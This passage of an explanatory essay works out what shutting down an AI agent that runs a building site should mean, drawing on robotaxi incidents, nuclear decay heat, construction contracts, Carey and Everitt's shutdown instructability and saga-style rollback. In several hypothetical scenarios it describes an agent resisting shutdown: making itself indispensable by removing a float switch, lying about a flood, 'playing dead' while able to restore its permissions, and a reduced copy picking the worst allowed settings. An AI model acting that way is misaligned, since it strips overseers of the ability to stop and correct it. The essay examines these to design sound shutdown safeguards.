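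*How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records a matching European project that began in January 2026. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a fenced building site would seem to qualify. It doesn't cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal, so it might not cover a robot carrying drums of solvent on that site.

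### How much room a stop needs

Even a well-chosen stop takes time and distance. Suppose a driverless cart brings steel from the gate at 2 metres per second. Its scanner detects a person, and half a second passes before the brakes take hold. They then slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second. Writing *v* for the speed, *t* for the reaction time and *a* for the braking rate, the cart travels

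*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*) = 2 × 0.5 + 4 / 2 = 3 metres.

It takes 2.5 seconds to do so, half a second of reaction and two seconds of braking. In the meantime the person may be walking towards it. ISO 13855, whose current edition appeared in 2024, gives a formula for how far a safeguard such as a scanner or light curtain has to be from a hazard:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*ₛ + *Z*

*K* is the speed at which people approach, which the standard puts at 1.6 metres per second for walking, and *T* is the total time until the machine is safe. *D*ₛ (subscript DS in the standard) allows for how far someone can reach before the safeguard responds, and *Z* covers other allowances such as measurement error. If *D*ₛ and *Z* total 1 metre, *S* is 1.6 × 2.5 + 1 = 5 metres. That is enough if the hazard stays in one place. Since the cart may be heading for the person, the required distance also includes its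 own 3 metres of travel, for a total of 8 metres.

Now suppose a load of steel doubles the cart's total weight. The same braking force slows it only half as quickly, so it takes 4.5 seconds and 5 metres to stop. The separation it needs rises to 13.2 metres, and a scanner with a range of 10 metres is no longer enough. The cart would have to slow down before anyone appeared. At 1 metre per second, the loaded cart needs a separation of only 6.5 metres.

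The calculation also shows why a shutdown order cannot replace an emergency stop. With the 60-second lease and one-second clock error described earlier, the cart could keep accepting instructions for 61 seconds after the order, long enough to travel 122 metres. The cart therefore needs an onboard safeguard to protect anyone in front of it, whether or not the agent is being shut down.

### Driverless cars

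Driverless cars are the best-documented machines that have to choose for themselves how to stop safely around the public. The industry calls the state they reach a "minimal risk condition". The engineering association SAE International defines it in J3016, its guide to driving automation, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The car may stop in its lane or get out of traffic first. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest achievable.

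His paper is about a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her, and its front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but at 1.83 seconds it began moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before stopping 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, she survived with injuries.

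The second movement was part of the design. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, says the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Exponent, the engineering consultancy that investigated the crash, also found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had been wrong about its own position. Cruise recalled the software on 950 units and said the update would have kept the car stationary.

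The car entered another stop mode 5.8 seconds after the impact because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs. Koopman notes that this mode supposedly triggered an "immediate stop" but slowed the car gradually. The car took another three seconds to stop. Without this mode, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Anyone defining shutdown in terms of a machine's existing commands would need to know what those commands do as well as their names.

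A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that the company hadn't pointed out the second movement in its first meetings with officials. It had relied on a video to show the movement, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

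Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should at least need a remote operator's approval before it moves again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. Requiring machines to wait for a person works only if enough people are available to respond.

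On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

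Waymo's data for the state regulator showed 1,593 stoppages during the December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. A spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 cases of people having to retrieve a car manually. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

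Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, so it could bring them back to their depots in waves. This was a better shutdown order than "stop" because it specified where the cars should end up and avoided moving them all at once. Waiting at a dark junction may be cautious for one car, but no single car's controller could have worked out that hundreds of cars doing so can block an ambulance.

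Another mass stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when Apollo Go cars, operated by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026), and a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors did open, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic (GDN Online). Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (Semafor, 2026).

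Remaining stationary was the hazard in Wuhan, but it would have prevented further injury in the Cruise collision. A stationary car can also run out of battery if its systems stay on. On 4 July 2026, gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco trapped around a dozen Waymo cars, and SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some of them ran out of battery. Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars. A robot that needs power to stay upright has the same problem, but it falls over when its battery runs out.

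### Leaving the stop to each machine

The right stop depends on the machine, what it is carrying and what is around it, so a shutdown order can't prescribe the same motion for everything on the site. It may not have to prescribe any motion, because each machine has its own controller and the manufacturer can program a suitable stop into it. The operator then sends one signal, and the crane brakes and holds its load, the pump relieves the pressure in its pipe, and the robot crouches. None of this requires the agent's cooperation or a connection to the data centres. It is also a reasonable reading of "safely coming to a halt", the phrase Soares and colleagues used for construction machinery.

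This arrangement seems best for machines doing the jobs they were built for, but the controller can still choose the wrong stop if its information is wrong or incomplete. The Cruise car's onboard system chose the wrong stop because it had misread the collision. A crane controller may have data on the weight on the hook and the wind speed, but none showing that workers have already bolted one corner of the panel to the building.

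Machines that share a load are also difficult to stop safely. Suppose two cranes are lowering a long beam, one at each end, at 0.3 metres per second. One crane brakes to a halt in 1 second and the other in 3, and each stop is fine for that crane. But the first end travels another 15 centimetres and the second another 45, which leaves the beam 30 centimetres out of level, and it may slide in its slings. Someone has to set up a joint stop for the pair before the lift begins.

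The arrangement is weakest when the agent has found a new use for a machine. Suppose it runs short of props and parks a telehandler, a forklift with an extending arm, so that the arm supports one edge of the half-poured slab. The manufacturer's normal shutdown procedure includes lowering the arm to the ground, which would bring down the edge of the slab. The controller cannot detect this danger. Simply cutting the power would be safer because valves hold the arm up, although hydraulic arms can sink slowly as oil leaks past the seals.

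Standards don't necessarily cover such cases. ISO's draft standard for balancing robots, for instance, covers intended use and specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse. An agent that improvises well will go beyond both. The operator could require the agent to declare any new use in advance, so that a person can decide how the machine should stop in that role and change its controller to match. This would slow the agent down, and it would work only if the agent recognised that the use was new. It may not, because a telehandler's sensors give similar readings whether it is holding up a slab or lifting a pallet.

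If the agent built the machine itself, the machine may have no manufacturer's stop. For example, the agent might have made a hoist from a spare motor, a drum and some cable, and written the local controller's software, including the stop. If an operator is shutting the agent down because it has started behaving suspiciously, they have little reason to trust a stop it wrote last month, and a test may not reveal a fault that appears only with a heavy load.

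For these machines, it seems wiser to require that cutting the power be safe, and to put the switch where the agent can't control it. The hoist would need a spring-closed brake that a person has checked. To test it, someone could raise a 2-tonne weight a few centimetres off the ground, cut the power and measure how far the weight slips. A balancing robot can't meet this requirement because it falls over without power, so the operator would have to forbid the agent to build one, or keep people far enough away that it can fall without hitting anybody.

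## Deciding what must keep running, and for how long

Cutting the power to a pit makes a well-built hoist safe, but it also stops the pumps, so the pit floods. Pumping is a residual function, an activity that must continue after the shutdown order to prevent harm. A definition of shutdown has to list these activities, state how long each must continue, and name who takes it over. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem, because a reactor needs cooling well after shutdown.

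### Cooling a reactor that is already off

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. To stop it, operators insert control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and nearly all the splitting ends within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay, which operators cannot switch off. According to *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026), this decay heat amounts to 6 to 7% of a reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) for a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat.

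Engineers often estimate how the heat falls with a formula credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. Write *P*₀ for the reactor's power before shutdown, *P* for the decay heat, *t* for the seconds since shutdown and *T* for the seconds the reactor had been running. The version in BYU's *Lecture 17 Nuclear Safety* then becomes

*P* / *P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

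For a reactor that has run for a year, *T* is about 31.6 million seconds, and the fractions of full power are:

- after one hour, 0.066 × (0.1944 − 0.0316) = 0.0107, or about 1.1%
- after one day, 0.066 × (0.1030 − 0.0316) = 0.0047, or about 0.5%

A 3,000 MW reactor still produces about 32 MW of heat an hour after shutdown and 14 MW after a day. Fourteen megawatts can boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour.

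Yoshida (2011), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, puts the heat at 6.5% of full power at first and a tenth of that after eight hours, very close to the formula's result. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992) gives rounder, higher figures of about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* warns that formulas of this kind tend to overestimate the heat, by up to a factor of two. It also notes that the papers cited for the Way–Wigner formula don't appear to contain it. A factor of two matters when choosing a pump, but the pump would have to keep running under any of these estimates.

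Reactor engineers have more than one term for "shut down". In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still hot and under pressure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cold shutdown* defines cold shutdown as having the coolant system at atmospheric pressure and below 200°F (93°C). Operators use cold shutdown when they need to open the reactor for refuelling or repairs, and GRS's *Cold shutdown* adds that a restart then takes more time and energy. The Commission's *RHR Shutdown Requirements* accepts that a plant can generally wait safely for a long time in hot standby, a condition similar to hot shutdown, but calls the ability to reach cold shutdown essential because some past events eventually required inspection and repairs. The fuel needs cooling in all three states.

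On 11 March 2011, the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down successfully after an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled the backup diesel generators for the cooling systems (Pulgam, Sudhir and Kataria, 2025, *Tidal energy and Thermal Runaway*). Pulgam, Sudhir and Kataria estimate that Unit 1 was still producing 16.7 MW of heat after an hour and 8.84 MW after a day, though these values are on the high side because their formula ignores the operating time. JAEA's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* (2013) attributes the accident to the loss of electric power, which left the plant unable to get rid of the heat. In May 2011, Wright's *Decay heat in Fukushima reactors* reported that the plant's operator had come to believe the fuel in Unit 1 melted on 12 March, within a day of the earthquake. By that May, the heat was down to about 30% of its value at the time of melting,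 and Wright expected it to take a year to reach 10% and five years to reach 2%.

Chemical plants have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Closing the feed valve doesn't stop a heat-producing reaction in the material already in the vessel, so the stirrer and the cooling water may have to run until that material is used up.

### Two time limits for the pumps

Suppose the floor of the site's pit measures 300 square metres and 30 cubic metres of groundwater seep in every hour. Without pumping, the water rises 10 centimetres an hour. If it does no harm until it reaches 60 centimetres and starts to soften the ground under the nearest props, the pumps can be off for six hours. Whoever takes over from the agent has to be ready by then.

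Decay heat fades by itself, but groundwater keeps coming until somebody fills in the pit or makes the basement watertight, so no pumping time chosen in advance will be right. The definition has to name the event that ends the pumping and a person responsible for bringing it about.

Most of the agent's tasks at the time of the shutdown order are not residual functions. The red lamp that warns aircraft about the crane is a residual function. A heater that keeps fresh concrete from freezing probably isn't, because a frozen slab costs money but hurts nobody who stays off it. An agent with a reason to keep running could describe almost any task as preventing harm, so people should agree on the list of residual functions before any shutdown order is given. Each entry should state what harm would follow if the function stopped, and how soon.

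### People, a float switch or a reduced agent

If the site crew takes over the pumps, the agent can shut down completely. Someone must then be able to reach the pit within six hours, including at night and on Sundays, and must know which inlet clogs and where the hose discharges. An agent that has run the pumps for months may be the only one with that information, so it has to write it down before anything goes wrong. Watching a pit round the clock for months also takes several people, and the work is dull enough that they may miss something.

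A float switch needs no attention on most days. It starts the pump when rising water lifts the float and stops it when the float sinks. Suppose the pump starts when the water reaches 30 centimetres and stops at 10, and the 20 centimetres in between hold 60 cubic metres. If the pump removes 90 cubic metres an hour and seepage adds 30, the pump clears that water in one hour and the pit refills in two. Anyone can test the switch by lifting the float.

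The float switch won't help if the power fails, the inlet clogs or a storm brings in more than 90 cubic metres an hour. The site needs a second pump, with a float set at 40 centimetres and an alarm that reaches a person. At the usual rate of seepage, there are two hours between the water reaching that float and any harm being done. The second pump also needs its own power supply, because a single event can disable the backup too, as the loss of the generators at Fukushima shows. With those additions, a float switch seems the best choice for an ordinary pit, because it works the same way whatever the reason for the agent's shutdown.

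Some residual functions are too complicated for a float. Suppose the site draws water from twelve wells around the pit, and pumping too hard on one side makes the ground sink under a neighbour's house. The agent has been adjusting the wells against one another as the weather changes. Until people or a purpose-built controller can do this, the operator might keep a reduced agent, a single copy with a small part of its former powers. Its terms could look like this:

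| Term | Reduced agent for the wells |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Set each pump's speed between a fixed minimum and maximum; read the water and ground sensors; send the readings to the duty engineer |
| Time limit | 12 hours from the shutdown order |
| Power to extend the limit | The duty engineer only, on site, for up to 12 hours at a time and 72 hours in total |
| On expiry | The pump controllers ignore the copy and run at preset speeds; an alarm calls the engineer |

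The copy must not do anything else, such as place orders, start programs or exchange messages with other agents. As with the leases, the pump controllers and the network have to enforce this, not the copy itself. If the operator is shutting the agent down for misbehaving, it is prudent to assume that the copy will choose the worst settings it is allowed. Somebody has to check beforehand that the house next door could withstand twelve hours of those settings. If it couldn't, either the fixed minimum and maximum have to be closer together, or people have to take over the job at once, even if they do it clumsily.

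The time limit depends on how long the replacement takes. If the engineer needs four hours to arrive and three to set the pumps by hand, a twelve-hour limit leaves five hours to spare. She shouldn't extend the limit based only on the copy's readings, because she can also measure the water in the wells with a weighted tape. The 72-hour cap exists because people can easily keep renewing a temporary arrangement that works.

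*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as reaching one of a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. Whoever builds the model chooses these states, which may include handing control to humans for the rest of the run. An agent "plays dead" if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the agent's surroundings, by the paper's measure, and still turn an agent that shuts down into one that doesn't. A reduced agent that can restore its own permissions is in this kind of state, though to anyone watching the crane and the order book it looks the same as one that can't.

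When the reduced agent's time limit expires, the expiry must not cause the harm the agent was there to prevent. If the pumps stopped after twelve hours, the engineer would have to choose between extending the limit and flooding the pit, and she would extend it every time. The preset speeds may waste electricity and suit the ground badly after a week of rain, but they only have to be tolerable for long enough that she can refuse to extend the limit.

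### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent that nobody can afford to stop has avoided shutdown without disobeying anyone. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called "shutdown instructability" that is meant to exclude such agents. Their model keeps the order of events in the 2015 button model, with a person's request in place of the button. *H* = 0 means that the person has requested shutdown, and *S* = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. *U* scores how things turn out for the person, with 0 as a neutral level. (It is therefore different from U_S, the agent's shutdown utility function.)

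An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets these conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the person requests shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down. The "do" means that this must hold even for a request that the person would not in fact have made.
- **Vigilance:** The person requests shutdown whenever the expected value of *U*, given what they can observe, is lower if the agent carries on than if it shuts down. The agent has to behave in a way that makes this certain.
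- **Caution:** E[*U*_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Here *U*_{S=0} is the score that would result if the agent shut down regardless of what the person requested, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

Carey and Everitt prove that the person can then expect a score of at least 0. Whenever shutting down is better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, the result is at least as good as shutting down, even if the person requests shutdown unnecessarily. So the expected score is at least E[*U*_{S=0}], and caution ensures that this is at least 0.

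Like the 2015 paper, theirs leaves the meaning of *S* = 0 largely open. They note that switching a system off directly could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network. Ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". But in their model *S* = 0 also covers subagents, so an agent that leaves a reduced copy in charge of the wells hasn't yet obeyed. One could use reactor engineers' terms and call the site's shutdown hot when only the reduced copy is running, and cold when that has stopped too. Obedience would then need two deadlines. The first might be 81 seconds, given the leases described earlier, and the second would be the 72-hour cap.

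### The agent nobody can spare

Suppose the agent has started wasting materials and annoying the neighbours, so leaving it running has an expected score of −10. It is also the only thing on the site that can control the pumps, so shutting it down would flood the pit, for a score of −100. A careful overseer compares the two scores and leaves the agent running. The second row of the table shows the same agent on a site with a working float switch.

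| | Agent carries on | Agent shuts down | What a careful overseer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent can run the pumps | −10 | −100 | Leaves it running | −10 |
| A float switch can take over | −10 | 0 | Orders shutdown | 0 |

In the first row, the agent is obedient, because it would shut down if asked, and the overseer is vigilant, because she is right not to ask. She is still worse off than the neutral level for as long as the pit needs pumping. Only caution fails, since E[*U*_{S=0}] is −100. The agent need not have planned this. It might have removed the float switch last spring to run the pumps on less electricity.

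If the agent were instead lying about the flood, and the overseer left it running because of the lie when shutting it down would have been better, she would not be vigilant, and the agent would have failed to ensure that she was. Vigilance therefore deals with an agent that only pretends to be indispensable, but caution is still needed when the agent really is.

Carey and Everitt find the same gap in "non-obstruction", an earlier proposal by Alexander Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down, and would still do so if they wanted something else. Carey and Everitt prove that this is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the change in what people want doesn't make them less vigilant. The agent in the first row can pass that test, because −10 is better than −100.

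### What caution still permits

Caution is a condition on an average, so good days can make up for bad ones. Suppose that on nine days in ten, shutting down the site agent scores +20, because it leaves behind useful work and a dry pit. On the tenth day there is a storm that only the agent can manage, and shutting it down scores −150. The average is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−150) = 18 − 15 = +3

so the agent counts as cautious. If carrying on through the storm scores −40, the overseer can't sensibly shut it down on the day when things are going worst.

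Carey and Everitt assume that *U* already reflects how much the person dislikes risk. This helps somewhat, since an operator who dreads floods might score the storm at −300, which would lower the average to −12. But the agent would pass again if storms came only one day in twenty, and the overseer would be just as stuck when one arrived.

When Gunter and colleagues summarise the condition, they give it as "It is never harmful to shut down", which is much stronger than the original. It would exclude the storm. Taken literally, it would also exclude nearly every building site, since there is always some chance that a brake fails. A more workable rule would apply the average separately to each situation the overseer can recognise:

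E[*U*_{S=0} | what the overseer observes] ≥ 0

She can see the storm, so she no longer counts calm days in the agent's favour. She still treats a hidden crack in a brake as only a probability.

The choice of zero matters as much as the averaging. Carey and Everitt point out that one can shift any utility function so that zero stands for whatever level is required. The shift doesn't affect vigilance, which compares two scores that move by the same amount, but it does affect caution, which compares one score with zero. Suppose the agent has built three floors worth +500, and shutting it down would cause a flood worth −100. If zero is the empty plot before the agent arrived, the total is +400 and the agent passes despite the flood. If zero is the site as it stands when the order arrives, with everything kept safe, the score is −100 and the agent fails. If zero is the finished building, almost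 any early shutdown fails, however gentle.

The second choice seems best for residual functions. Under the first, an agent that did good work in spring could count as cautious even if switching it off in autumn would be dangerous.

### What the agent has to do before any order

E[*U*_{S=0}] depends on everything the agent has done before the shutdown order, and by then it may be too late to fit a float switch. A cautious agent therefore has to prepare for shutdown while it is working normally. It shouldn't dig below the water table until somebody has tested the float switch, or take over the twelve wells until their controllers have preset speeds. In general, it shouldn't start anything that depends on its continued operation until it has arranged a substitute. This will sometimes delay the building, and a designer who rewards the agent only for speed can expect it to skip these steps.

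Even a well-prepared site has moments when stopping is dangerous. Suppose the crane makes 40 lifts a day, and for 30 seconds of each lift a sudden stop could swing the panel into a scaffold. That is 20 minutes a day, or about 1.4% of the time, which would hardly affect an average over the whole day. But people are more likely to order a shutdown when they see the crane doing something strange, so the chance of the order arriving in those 20 minutes is probably higher than 1.4%. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a long-running agent as a series of shutdown problems, one for each time step. The agent would then have to be cautious about a lift planned for 10:15 whatever the average for the day, and it might have to choose a slower route for the panel or ask people to leave the scaffold.

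Nobody can calculate E[*U*_{S=0}] for a real building site. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that caution and vigilance refer to the person's true utility function, and that anyone who had this function could tell the agent to maximise it. The operator can at least run a drill. Once a week, when the water is at 10 centimetres, somebody disconnects the agent from the pumps for three hours and watches the pit. After two hours the water should reach the float and the pump should start. If it doesn't, the water will be at 40 centimetres by the end of the drill, which is still below the level that does harm. The operator can't learn from a drill in dry weather what would happen in a storm, but would find out if somebody, or the agent, had removed the float switch.

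## Deciding what to do with unfinished work

The pit floods within hours if nobody pumps it, but the half-poured slab may stand on its props for weeks, so the operator has more choice about what to do with the slab. The agent could leave it as it is, make it safe and leave it, finish the pour, or take everything down.

### Four options for the slab

Suppose the finished slab will be 12 metres by 10 metres and 20 centimetres thick, which takes 24 cubic metres of concrete. When the shutdown order arrives, half the concrete, about 29 tonnes, is in place. It is still wet and ends in a loose slope where the pour stopped.

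| Option | Hazard left behind | How long the agent stays active | What is lost | Can people change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Props nobody has checked, with open access underneath | 81 seconds at most, until its lease expires | Probably the concrete already poured | Yes, but after a few hours only by cutting back the edge |
| Make it safe and leave it | A weak slab on checked props, behind a fence | 1.5 hours | A few days, and the slab will have a joint | Yes, they can continue from the joint or demolish it later |
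| Finish the pour | A weak slab on props, with twice the weight | 5 hours | Almost nothing | Only by breaking out twice as much concrete |
| Take it down | None at the end, but unstable work on the way | 30 hours, spread over several days | Concrete, reinforcement and labour | Only by building it again |

To make the slab safe, the agent would fix a board across the end of the pour so the concrete sets with a straight edge. It would also check the props, cover the concrete so it doesn't dry out, and close off the area underneath.

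"Finishing the current step" could mean finishing the whole floor, or even the whole building. As with the residual functions, people should agree in advance on the stopping points and a time limit for reaching each one.

The agent has the same options for the other unfinished jobs. It can make the panel safe by lowering it to the ground, which takes minutes, and the solvent safe by locking the drums in a store with a tray underneath to catch leaks. Without an order to get rid of the drums, the agent also has no reason to empty them into the pit.

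### How people halt a construction project

Building contracts have long defined what "stop" means on a site full of unfinished work. FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017), a standard contract from the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, lets the engineer who administers the contract for the client suspend some or all of the work at any time. By default, the contractor then leaves the suspended work unfinished but must "protect, store and secure" it against deterioration, loss or damage.

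The engineer has to state the cause of the suspension, which determines who bears the consequences. FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2010), an earlier edition for projects financed by development banks, made stating the cause optional. If the contractor isn't to blame, the client normally pays the extra costs and extends the deadline. After 28 days, the contractor can also claim payment for materials that should have arrived by then, such as the site's steel, provided they meet the contract and the contractor has marked them as the client's property. After 84 days, the contractor can ask to resume. If another 28 days pass without permission, it can eventually drop the suspended work and no longer has to protect it. A contractor that caused the suspension gets none of these rights and still has to protect the work.

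When work resumes, the contractor and the engineer inspect everything together. The engineer records any deterioration and the contractor repairs it.

*Suspension and resumption of work under FIDIC contract terms*, an In Principle article by two lawyers in Poland, points out that the contractor remains responsible for the site during a suspension. It also has to keep people and equipment ready, because the order to resume can come at any time. This works because the contractor is still there. If the site agent has been doing the contractor's job, suspending the agent removes whoever was supposed to protect the slab. A definition of shutdown for the site therefore has to name a person or company that takes on this duty the moment the agent stops. A contractor who caused the trouble can still be left in charge of a fence, because the engineer can inspect the fence and the contractor wants to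 be paid, but a misbehaving agent has no such financial incentive.

Some projects stop for much longer. The NRC's *Commission Policy Statement on Deferred Plants* (1987) covers US nuclear power plants whose construction has stopped. A plant is "deferred" if its owner has stopped building, or cut back to maintenance, but keeps the construction permit. It is "terminated" if the owner has announced that building has stopped for good. Within 30 days of deciding to defer a plant, the owner should tell the regulator why it is stopping, when it expects to resume, and how it will look after the equipment and records. At least 120 days before the planned restart, the owner should report the plant's condition and any changes to the design or the rules since building stopped.

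After terminating a project, the owner still has to keep to the permit's terms until the regulator withdraws it, and should submit a plan for winding up the site. If the owner preserves a terminated plant as carefully as a deferred one, it can restart the project under the same rules. Whoever shuts down the building site should likewise record whether the project is paused or over. If the site is closing for the winter, somebody has to maintain the props, the drawings and the agent's saved state, whereas if the project is over, the slab will eventually have to come down.

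Records are very important under the policy, and the NRC warns that equipment without adequate maintenance and documentation may have to be replaced before a plant can restart. Similarly, if nobody can show what reinforcement or concrete went into a slab, the next builder may have to break it out even if it is sound. The agent should therefore keep those records as it works. Even good records and inspections have limits, and advisers who reviewed the proposed policy told the NRC that it wasn't clear whether such a programme would prevent or detect every type of deterioration.

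### Why a half-built structure can be weak

A fence and a cover aren't enough to protect the slab and the walls around it, because a structure can be at its weakest when it is partly built. In a finished building, floors keep walls from toppling, beams keep columns upright, and hardened concrete carries its own weight. During construction, some of those parts are missing or haven't gained their strength yet.

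Take the 2-tonne panel from the crane, and suppose that it is 3 metres high, 1.85 metres wide and 15 centimetres thick. If the agent stands it on edge and releases the hook, only the panel's own weight resists the wind. That weight acts 7.5 centimetres from the edge it would tip over, so it can resist a turning force of

19,600 newtons × 0.075 metres = 1,470 newton-metres.

The wind pushes on 5.55 square metres at an average height of 1.5 metres, so it can tip the panel at a pressure of about 177 newtons per square metre, which takes a wind of roughly 15 metres per second (55 km/h). Once a floor connects the top of the panel to the rest of the building, the same wind cannot tip it. The instruction "finish the current step" is therefore dangerous if the step ends when the panel touches the ground, so the step should end when the panel is braced.

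Fresh concrete has almost no strength, so the props carry its full 29 tonnes. In mild weather, ordinary concrete typically takes about a week to reach two-thirds of its design strength. Concrete on only one half of a formwork table can also tip the table over, even though the same weight spread across the whole table would hold it down.

A building being taken apart goes through the same weak stages as when it was built, often without the temporary braces that were there the first time. Removing a floor leaves the walls beside it standing free again. If someone orders the agent to stop immediately while it is dismantling the site, the structure may be left in worse condition than when the first order arrived.

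### Undoing steps in reverse order

Database designers had a tamer version of this problem in the 1980s. Some jobs took hours or days, and locking the data for that long held up everybody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into shorter steps, T₁ to Tₙ, that other jobs can run between. Each step has a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ, which is a later action that offsets it. The database guarantees that either every step is completed or compensating actions amend the part that ran. If the job stops after step *j*, the full sequence is

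T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The order of undoing the steps matters for the slab. The agent put up the props (T₁), laid the reinforcement (T₂) and poured the concrete (T₃). Undoing these steps in the same order would start by removing the props from under 29 tonnes of concrete.

A compensating action doesn't erase the original one. If the agent cancels the steel, the supplier may keep a fee and may already have cut the beams to length. Some steps have no compensating action at all:

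| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Order the steel | Cancel the order | A fee, and perhaps beams that fit no other building |
| Put up the props | Take them down | Lost labour |
| Pour the concrete | **None** that recovers the concrete; breaking it out clears the space | Rubble and damaged reinforcement |
| Move the solvent to the collection point | Move it back | Nothing |
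| Burn the solvent at a licensed plant | **None**, but nobody wants it back | Exhaust gases and residue |
| Empty the solvent into the pit | **None**; cleaning removes only part of it | Polluted groundwater |

The table shows that a step isn't bad just because it has no compensating action. Burning the solvent properly, for example, is the best way to deal with it. But it is sensible to leave such steps until late in a job. If the agent waits to pour the concrete until it has confirmed that it can get the steel, a failed steel order costs much less.

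Sagas also assume that the system can discard a step that stopped halfway, as though it had never begun, but a half-finished pour stays where it is. The agent can get closer to the database model by pouring the slab in four sections, each with its own edge board. It then has at most a quarter of the slab to finish before it can stop cleanly.

Other people may also have built on the agent's work. Suppose the formwork crew has bolted a guard rail to the slab's edge. The agent can't compensate for the pour without dealing with the rail, and the crew may be relying on it. Similarly, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that when several software agents work at the same time, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

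### What AI agents can undo so far

Researchers have done little work on undoing AI agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. None of them measured how well an agent's effects on outside systems could be rolled back after its authority had lapsed. A shutdown creates that situation once the leases expire.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents built on language models. It saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step, so another program can compensate for the step even if the original agent is unavailable. This is useful for a shutdown, but SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out the compensating actions, and the model can get them wrong.

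*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves more of this into ordinary software. The system logs every action an agent takes through its tools, finds the matching compensating action (such as "cancel flight" for "book flight"), and runs these in reverse order if the work fails. Developers can specify the pairs in advance, and the system queries a language model only if they haven't.

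In one test by Perera and colleagues, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two, a much simpler task than closing a building site. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With a more capable model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. On another problem, SagaLLM ran without its usual limits and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. The comparison between RAC and SagaLLM is tentative because each test had only three runs and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could use it.

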